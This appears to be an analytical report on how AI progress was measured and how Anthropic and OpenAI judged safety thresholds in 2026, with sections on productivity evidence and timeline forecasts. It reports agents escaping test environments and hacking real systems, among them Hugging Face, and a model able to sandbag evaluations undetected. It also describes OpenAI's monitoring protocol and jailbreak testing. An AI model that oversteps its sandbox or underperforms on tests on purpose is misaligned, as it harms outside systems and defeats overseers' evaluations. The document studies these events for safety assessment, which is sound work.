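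Those estimates rest on a rule of thumb that an increase of five points on Epoch's index goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon, as it did among the models METR has tested. Forecasters have used this rule to convert the index scores of newer models into hours. Under the rule, a model that scores 25 points higher gets a time horizon 32 times as long. Nobody has checked whether the rule holds for the newest models.

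OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of the 16-minute figure. The following results come from fitting the S-shaped curve that METR uses, with 170 minutes as the middle of the shorter band and twice that as the middle of the longer one.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Length of task at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
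| Length of task at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result matches Naam's figure, though partly by luck, because he corrected for unsolvable requests and faulty tools and the results in the table are not corrected for either. His figure is still evidently roughly right.

The table also seems to support his claim that the 80% time horizon at OpenAI is growing far more slowly than benchmarks imply. It rose by about 30% in seven months, while the 50% time horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling every five months. But the 80% figures are fragile because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it. If agents had completed 10% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the March figure would be 28 minutes, and the 80% time horizon would appear to have shrunk. Naam had more of OpenAI's data, but the 80% time horizon is still a poor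 measure of the trend. Nine and 16 minutes also fall in the range where Fithian found that success on METR's tasks hardly depends on length, so a small change in the success rate could change the result a lot.

Even so, a gap of 33 times calls for an explanation, and there are at least two good ones.

First, the two sets of times may describe different kinds of programmers. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the project, and an expert who knows the work can be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long the company's own researchers would take, dividing by ten reduces the gap from 33 to about three for OpenAI and from 41 to about four for Google. If it estimates how long an ordinary programmer would take, the correction doesn't apply. In either case, METR timed people doing its short tasks, while OpenAI relied on a model's estimates.

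The second is that the tasks differ. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and mostly automatic scoring. A researcher's request may be vague, depend on a conversation from the day before, or turn out to be impossible. METR found that maintainers of real software would reject about half of the repairs that pass automatic tests. A stricter standard of that kind could easily account for the remaining factor of three or four.

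Researchers also choose what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved. Suppose that in spring a researcher gives an agent 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, all of the same length, and it completes 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Its overall rate is 74%. By autumn it completes 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, so the researcher gives it 50 of each. The overall rate falls to 62.5%, even though the agent has become better at both. The rate can also overstate what agents can do, because researchers don't delegate work they expect an agent to ruin. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what agents did at OpenAI in August.

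Naam is right that a benchmark result of nine hours doesn't mean an AI can do nine hours of dependable research work. His evidence is weaker on how fast agents are improving, and it is also compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, where AI helped mainly as an assistant. For an attacker who can retry, the length of task that agents complete 50% of the time is more relevant, and in OpenAI's records that length is growing quickly.

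### Code counts and staff estimates

Companies often cite the amount of code that AI writes to support claims about faster research. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

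Outsiders learn even less from the share of code that AI writes. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day still writes 100 by hand but now merges 800, AI's share is 87.5%. That share is the same whether the extra 700 lines are a valuable new experiment or a tool that nobody needed.

Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, tried to work out what eight times the code implies for research. He concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A standard formula from economics shows how much depends on them:

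increase in research output = (increase in useful code)^s

where s is the share of a researcher's work that consists of coding. If s is 40%, eight times the code gives 8^0.4, or 2.3 times the research. If s is 20%, it gives only 1.5 times. If the new code is also twice as wordy, so that the useful amount has grown fourfold, the 40% case falls from 2.3 to 1.7. Reasonable people could choose any of these values, and the code count doesn't help them decide.

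Staff estimates are higher still. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls in October that it made them about 12 times as productive. This was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

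Someone who becomes 12 times as fast at half of a job, and no faster at the rest, finishes the whole job only 1.85 times as fast. A researcher may also wait for computing power or for a colleague's decision, and AI shortens neither wait. So people could honestly report a 12-fold speedup on the work they had in mind even if the company progresses only twice as fast.

Staff can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted the claim that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, and guessed that the true effect was like having everyone work about 1.55 times as fast. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence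 about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Better survey questions might give more reliable estimates of how much AI raises productivity. METR (2026) designed a survey that asks people about the value of what they produce and how much money they would want to give up AI tools. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would sacrifice to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team, or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6). If agents made them 12 times as productive, they should have been willing to give up 92% of their colleagues. The two figures come from different companies, and a hypothetical sacrifice is easy to offer, but a question that makes people weigh one loss against another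 probably deserves more trust than a quick poll.

### Agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR later briefly investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure that month. According to dprkay, that breach happened on July 19, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests.

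Anthropic disclosed four cases between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

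These incidents are better evidence of autonomous hacking than any test on an artificial network. The designers of a cyber range choose its weaknesses and make sure that the attack is possible, but nobody had done this for the outside systems in these incidents. The agents had to work out several steps without a person directing each one. Anyone who believed in early 2026 that agents could take over only simulated networks had good reason to change their mind by September.

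But in these incidents, people had given the models a hacking task, tools and a large computing budget. A criminal with an ordinary account would also face the safeguards on a released product. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of what the public can do with them. Causing a catastrophe would also take much more than breaking into one system.

Assessors can't calculate a success rate from the incidents alone, because they would also need to know how many test runs could have reached an outside system. Four break-ins would be a rate of 1% in 400 such runs, but 0.001% in 400,000. Some incidents may also have gone unnoticed, and outsiders hear mainly about those that companies choose to disclose. Gear Live (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left their isolated environment and occupied part of someone else's website. OpenAI called this "an instance of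 misalignment" rather than a security breach, and said it was still working out how to disclose such events.

The models' motives are harder to judge from these incidents. A person who had been assured that a network was fake might also attack it in good faith, but the models in Anthropic's cases carried on despite evidence that the networks were real, which counts against them. This matters for threat models in which an AI system causes harm by itself, because it suggests that an assigned task and a mistaken belief could be enough, without a hostile aim. It also makes hacking tests themselves dangerous, since the isolation of the test environment has to hold against the ability being measured.

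According to OpenAI's September post, after the July events the company shut down the service that ran its training environments, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Computing power used for that training fell sharply. In August, after early signs of critical hacking ability in Astra, OpenAI placed further restrictions on that model alone. Over the following week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by another 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total hardly changed.

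## How companies have judged whether a threshold was crossed

No single test settled whether AI had crossed a company's threshold in three cases from 2025 and 2026. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August 2026 before it knew whether the model had reached the Critical tier for hacking. Anthropic had acted under similar uncertainty about weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. During 2026, Anthropic also had to decide whether AI had sped up the company's research enough to cross its automated-research threshold.

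### Claude Opus 4 and the "cannot rule out" rule

In 2025 Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Anthropic had released every earlier model under level 2, which meant training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding it against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

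Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some harmless tasks used as proxies for weapons work. It was stronger on tasks about acquiring a virus, and its responses were more worrying when experts tried to get dangerous help from it. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, improved only modestly and did not come near the threshold.

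None of this showed that a novice could make a weapon with Opus 4, and Anthropic did not claim that it did. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". That was enough because, as Anthropic explained at the time, its policy required the higher level if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

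This rule shifts the burden of proof. Under the more usual arrangement, somebody has to show that a model is dangerous before the developer adds safeguards, so unclear evidence changes nothing. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, somebody has to show that the model is safe enough to go without them, so unclear evidence leads to safeguards. Which is better depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. In the simplest case, where safeguards would prevent the whole loss, a developer should add them if

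chance that the model is dangerous × loss if it is released unprotected > cost of the safeguards

A benchmark can be good enough for deciding whether to add safeguards even if it is too weak to prove that a model is dangerous. If the loss from an unprotected dangerous model would be 20 times the cost of safeguards, they are worth having once the chance of danger exceeds 5%. In the earlier invented example, passing a knowledge test raised that chance from 20% to 32%, and failing it cut the chance to 2.4%. A developer using the 5% limit would add safeguards if the model passed but not if it failed, while one that waited until danger was more likely than not would add none in either case.

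The rule also handles saturated tests sensibly. If every new model passes a test, the test can't show that a model is below the threshold, so the developer has to find better evidence or keep the safeguards.

But Anthropic never said how small a chance counts as ruling something out, and two careful people could easily disagree. When it adopted level 3, it also had to rule out the need for level 4, which raised the same problem.

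The burden of the safeguards also matters, and here it was bearable. Anthropic had started preparing them after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before it knew whether it would need them. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only about biological weapons. The classifiers moderately increased the computing needed and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its protections.

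More than 100 security controls protected the model itself. One limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems. If a model's files took up a terabyte and the limit were ten megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which would give the company time to notice.

Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. In hindsight, the more serious problem was whether the protections worked, because a cautious judgment about a threshold is worth much less if nobody checks the safeguards that follow from it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company had by then disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in its classifiers and had raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

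### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic gave up this system of preset levels on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as a binary trigger that required Anthropic to halt training when a model's capabilities crossed a set line, unless the company was sure the model was safe. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish risk reports in which it argues from evidence how large each danger is and whether its precautions are adequate. A model no longer needs a fixed set of protections before Anthropic can continue work on it.

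The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* lists three main changes to the pledge. Anthropic now separates its own plans from what it recommends to the whole industry. It must publish a roadmap of its safety goals. Outsiders review the risk reports, provided they know the field well, have reason to be candid and have no major conflicts of interest. The newspaper adds that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

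Anthropic's reasons were mostly about what other companies and lawmakers did. It had hoped that its first policy would lead other companies to adopt similar ones, and that these would become industry standards or the basis of laws. GovAI counted 11 other companies with comparable frameworks, but no US federal law followed. Kaplan argued that without a rule that binds everyone, a company that stops alone just falls behind "if competitors are blazing ahead". The least careful developers would then have the most capable models.

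Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and supported the change, said the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. In his view, people who thought Anthropic had irrevocably committed itself had misunderstood the document.

Critics start from the same facts. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the pledge to pause was the only line in the 2023 policy that bound the company. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it withdrew it. The article criticizes Anthropic for dropping the pledge once keeping it became a disadvantage, though it accepts the argument about competitors and does not claim that money caused the change.

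That complaint is hard to answer. A promise to stop matters only when the company wants to continue, and if the company can rewrite the promise at that point, the promise doesn't restrain it. Karnofsky's reply makes the change look more honest, but in it he concedes that the old policy never bound Anthropic as firmly as many people believed. The remaining restraint was the embarrassment of backing down in public, and in February 2026 Anthropic evidently decided it could bear that.

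The company did offer new reports in exchange. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz admits he was wrong to doubt their value, since they contain a lot of information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic was not obliged to disclose. Whether disclosure can replace a promise depends on how the company responds when there is bad news in a report. Its judgments about automated research were the first real test of that.

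### Ten months of judgments about automated research

In its first risk report, published in February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were already saturated. The company had to rely on other evidence, including a small survey of staff who used the model, so its judgment depended a good deal on the opinions of a few employees.

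METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in the survey as a "no". It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a major field. The absence of public signs is fairly weak evidence, since a company could automate much of its research without telling anyone.

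By April the tests could no longer help much in judging whether a model had crossed the threshold. hugobowne's *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model beat the best human results on every task in the company's set for automated research. On one task, it made a low-level program run 399 times as fast, compared with 190 times for Opus 4.6 and 252 for the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had beaten its successor, so the task had not ranked models reliably even before the set was saturated. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not met the threshold. It attributed the unusually large improvement over earlier models to discoveries made by people, and judged that the model could not replace Anthropic's researchers, especially the senior ones. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

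The second risk report, in August, reached the same conclusion. According to an article on Webull, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had probably not doubled its speed, and that the threshold was not met. The company was less sure than before because its most concrete tests were saturating.

The public version put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR had also read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. The public wording was accurate, but most readers would have assumed a wider margin. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. When METR later estimated the growth in Anthropic's benchmark index, its interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. METR understandably thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned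 toward thinking they hadn't.

In its August report, Anthropic assessed the models it had on July 15 against its latest revision of the threshold, which had taken effect only a week earlier, on July 8.

| Date (2026) | Anthropic's document | Position on automated research |
|---|---|---|
| February | First risk report | Risk very low |
| April | Evaluation of Mythos Preview | Threshold not met, with less confidence than before |
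| August | Second risk report | Threshold not met, with confidence lowered again |
| November 2 | Amended share prospectus | Company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Evaluation of Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though that is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the prospectus | Threshold met, because of what the company expects from future models |

On November 5 METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, compared the finding with Anthropic's policy and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the remark and did not find it surprising.

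Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the doubling alone is not enough to support it. The policy compares the speed of progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. By METR's best guesses, AI's own contribution was a factor of about 1.67, less than two, but these estimates are very uncertain. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen, so Cotra could be right if AI's contribution was still growing in November.

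Anthropic reached its own determination five days later on the same ground. The amended prospectus states that the company has met the threshold because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it has observed from current models. This is compatible with the evaluation of Mythos 5.2 a day earlier, which concerned a single model rather than the direction of the company's research. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian account, likewise describes the decision as a reassessment of future risk, not the result of a new discovery.

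Acting on expectations makes sense here because benchmark results show faster progress only after the research that produced it is over. In the November 2 version of the prospectus, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. The prospectus doesn't specify the models, the size of the expected speed-up or the date, and Anthropic removed its forecasts from METR's public report. Zinner found no announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

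The news may have appeared in a document for investors because of the risk of lawsuits. Shareholders in the United States can sue a company that hid a serious risk when it sold them shares, so the company has a reason to warn them early. It has less reason to do so in a safety report, where an admission mainly creates work for the company.

Anthropic's plans for record-keeping, security research and outside review apply once the threshold is crossed, and the company said in the prospectus that it was still evaluating the implications. In a November 5 statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish had promised a fuller report within weeks on where the company stood.

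Then on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced more substantial steps. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. The delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

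Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary precaution with no incident behind it, and the newspaper's report doesn't connect it with the threshold, so it is impossible to say how much the November 10 decision contributed. Amodei also recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. The difference is consistent with the new policy, in which Anthropic explains that its own plans fall short of its recommendations because there are limits to what one developer can do alone.

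### Astra and the Critical tier

OpenAI moved much faster. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on August 7, a day after concluding from a few days of tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. The company stopped internal work on Astra wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it.

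OpenAI paused training for two weeks that summer because of the Hugging Face incident, a break-in in which Astra played no part. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18. The break-in did more than the threshold to stop the training, but the threshold determined how strictly OpenAI treated Astra afterwards.

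The new monitoring uses detectors that examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to stop the activity if they can't. This applies the "cannot rule out" rule to a single run instead of a whole model. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored, and an agent could still do a lot of damage in the hour allowed for the alert and review.

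On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical tier. It had several kinds of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.
- Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a private test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model in the High tier, and used much less output to do it. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
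- In assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a file let it run commands on the computer.
- It also found several flaws in a well-protected operating system and used them to go from an ordinary account to full control.

The expert assessments are the most convincing part, because an attack on real software either works or fails, and the model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. But it is unclear from them which of the two ways to meet the definition applied to Astra. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many" critical systems "without human intervention". The announcement describes attacks on one browser and one operating system, and says Astra can work without a person guiding each step, which is a looser standard. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of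 attack on well-protected targets, given only a goal. The attacks described may come closer to that, but OpenAI doesn't specify which condition it thought Astra had met. It may have had further evidence. In any case, OpenAI had far more evidence than it needed, because it has to act when it can't rule a danger out.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, confirmed the finding on September 1, and released Astra on September 3. By the time the company announced that the model was in the Critical tier, it had judged the safeguards sufficient, so the halt that the tier formally requires had no effect.

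The safeguards were nonetheless much stronger than before. In OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still get at least one answer 59% of the time, down from more than 99% with the older model. Other protections, such as separate classifiers and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, should lower the real figure considerably. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that this would also block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their own systems.

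OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misuse its abilities unprompted. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and can, when told to, deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI has not found it doing so unprompted, but this ability makes it riskier to rely on a low score as evidence that a later model is below a threshold.

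### Close calls, saturated tests and self-assessment

Anthropic and OpenAI did not always respond to unclear evidence in the same way. For Opus 4 and Astra, uncertainty led to stronger safeguards. On automated research, Anthropic repeatedly lowered its confidence in its conclusion between February and August but did not change the conclusion. In November, METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Under the 2025 rule, such doubt would have required the next level of protection.

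One can defend treating the two risks differently. Classifiers for biological weapons are inexpensive and block little ordinary work, whereas nobody knows exactly which safeguards would make very fast AI research safe, and Anthropic would lose its position if it slowed the research. METR also agreed that the risk from the July models was low. But this means that when neither safety nor danger had been proven, Anthropic took precautions only where they had few drawbacks.

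In both of the 2026 cases, the companies no longer had useful benchmarks when they had to decide. OpenAI's replacements were better than Anthropic's, mostly because hacking is easier to check than how much AI speeds up research. An expert can confirm a break-in within minutes, but nobody can rerun a year of research without AI to see how much slower it would have been. Anthropic therefore fell back on surveys, an index built from other benchmarks, and forecasts.

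Each company also wrote its own threshold, chose the evidence and announced the result. Outside reviewers improved the outcome where they had access. METR caught the miscounted survey answer and calculated the 1.97 figure, which the public version of the report had obscured. But METR could not overrule Anthropic, which could remove anything from METR's account.

A company that judges itself will find it easier to admit crossing a threshold when the admission has few consequences. Anthropic had its biological safeguards ready before it released Opus 4. In November, it declared the automated-research threshold met, nine months after dropping the pledge that might have forced it to stop. Critics of the policy change tend to overlook that a company that would have to halt might never have made that announcement.

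It also means these cases can't show whether a threshold would stop a company from doing something it badly wanted to do. OpenAI's decision of August 7 comes closest to showing this, because the company announced its doubts about Astra within a day and stopped work it did not yet have the controls for.

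## Forecasts of when thresholds will be reached

Anthropic and OpenAI found it hard to tell whether AI had already crossed their thresholds. Forecasters' estimates of when AI will cross a threshold range from 2027 into the next century. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about the pace of AI, but a substantial part comes from how the question is worded.

### Two questions about nearly the same event

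For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In autumn 2023, they asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. For both questions, they told respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

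The gap is strange, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People answering about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further off. Some may also have thought about adoption despite the instructions. This is plausible, since even a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes the occupations question as requiring economic deployment, which the wording ruled out.

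The two forecasts are much closer at the early end, with a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations. People preparing for a catastrophe should care more about those dates than about the medians.

The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Half of the researchers named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and the other half gave the probability that it would be reached by a given year. The date by which machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 17 years away in the first group's forecasts and 34 years away in the second group's.

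AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a newer survey, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account, the dates had moved to 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, so the gap was still 56 years. Only 10% of those invited replied. The survey probably underrepresented researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues it sampled. The answers also predate METR's first time horizons, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

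Wording can matter even more for remote dangers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites the institute's earlier survey on human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the institute asked for a one-in-X chance and listed some examples, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

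*Introducing LEAP* records that the institute also changed how it reported a result from its expert panel. The report had presented 23% as the probability of a rapid-progress scenario by 2030, but the experts had estimated what share of the panel would say that this scenario best matched reality. An expert could answer 23% either because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it.

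The panel's 2026 forecast of AGI needs similar care. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. A majority of the panel has to agree that such a system exists. In April and May, the median expert's date was 2050, but only on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. So

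chance of AGI by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

On the same figures, the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. This is rough, because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

The same experts thought AI would probably complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, so one group's forecasts for the two milestones are 20 years apart.

### How a trend becomes a date

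Forecasters can also extend a trend. This is hard with ordinary benchmark scores because, as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out, nobody has yet written the tests that would challenge the AI of 2035. A time horizon has no maximum, so Kwa and colleagues could project it forward. The calculation is short:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

Naam reports an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's capability index, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Suppose the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and the target is a work-year of 2,000 hours. Then

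log₂(2,000 ÷ 40) = 5.6 doublings

5.6 × 3.6 months ≈ 20 months

AI would reach the target in about July 2028. If the real tasks that AI can do are 33 times shorter than benchmarks imply, as Naam calculates for OpenAI, task length would have to double five more times (log₂ 33). At the same rate, that would take another 18 months and move the date to January 2030. Even a hundredfold gap would add only seven doublings, or about two years.

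| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | The same, with a 33-fold gap | Doubling every 7 months | The same, with a 33-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | June 2027 | January 2029 | January 2028 | January 2031 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | January 2030 | March 2030 | February 2033 |

All eight dates start from the same 40-hour figure, which was converted from an index and is well beyond the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably with its earlier tasks. As Lewis argues, the index may not have equal units, so nobody knows whether the next doubling will be as easy as the last.

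The doubling time could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep increasing the computing power for one kind of training so quickly. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet. If AI is speeding up AI research, the doubling time could shorten further.

Adding a fixed 18 months assumes that the gap between benchmarks and real work stays constant, but Naam believes it is growing. OpenAI's records allow a projection that doesn't depend on the gap. In October its agents had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about two hours and 13 minutes, and that length had doubled roughly every five months since March. At that rate, it would reach a work-year, which is 9.8 doublings away, at the end of 2030. Seven months of data are limited evidence for a four-year projection,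 but they describe real research tasks. The 33-fold figure comes from 80% success rates, whereas the 40 hours is best read as a horizon at 50%.

The weakest assumption is that a long horizon means AI has a dangerous ability. The forum post's guess was that companies would need horizons of about six months before AI roughly doubled the speed of their research. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress was already about twice as fast by October 2026, mostly because of AI. Horizons were probably still measured in days then, so AI may have reached the threshold well before the horizon that was supposed to signal it. For weapons, AI could reach the horizon first, since an agent that can do a year of programming may still be unable to help a novice keep cells alive.

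### Current forecasts, by milestone

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several events that people may mean when they discuss timelines, including the development of a system with particular abilities, people no longer taking part in AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone. Forecasts made in November 2026 make more sense when sorted by the event they predict.

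The earliest forecasts are for automated research. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, now considers a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, previously had a median of about 2030. The largest single reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, because an acceleration of the size it described would put AI five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives, said on November 13 that AI would match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, or "possibly only a couple of months" (quoted by Buntz in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*).

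Forecasts vary more for AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate every white-collar job will exist before 2028. Patel expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but AI's rapid progress in mathematics did much to change his mind. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a November 27 debate, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil still saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

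According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months. Mother Jones describes his forecast as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect such risks to be a few years away. Lifland is also very worried that people could lose control of their future within three to 12 months.

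Averaging Lifland's 2027 and Erdil's 2040 would be a mistake, because Lifland is forecasting a machine that does AI research and Erdil is forecasting the automation of all work. Both forecasts could be correct, though Erdil would probably reject Lifland's date.

The early forecasts are also less independent than they look. Several rest on the same METR report, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mother Jones adds that the field is small. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and has issued a similar warning. The forecasts could still be right, but five people who have read one report provide much less evidence than five separate studies.

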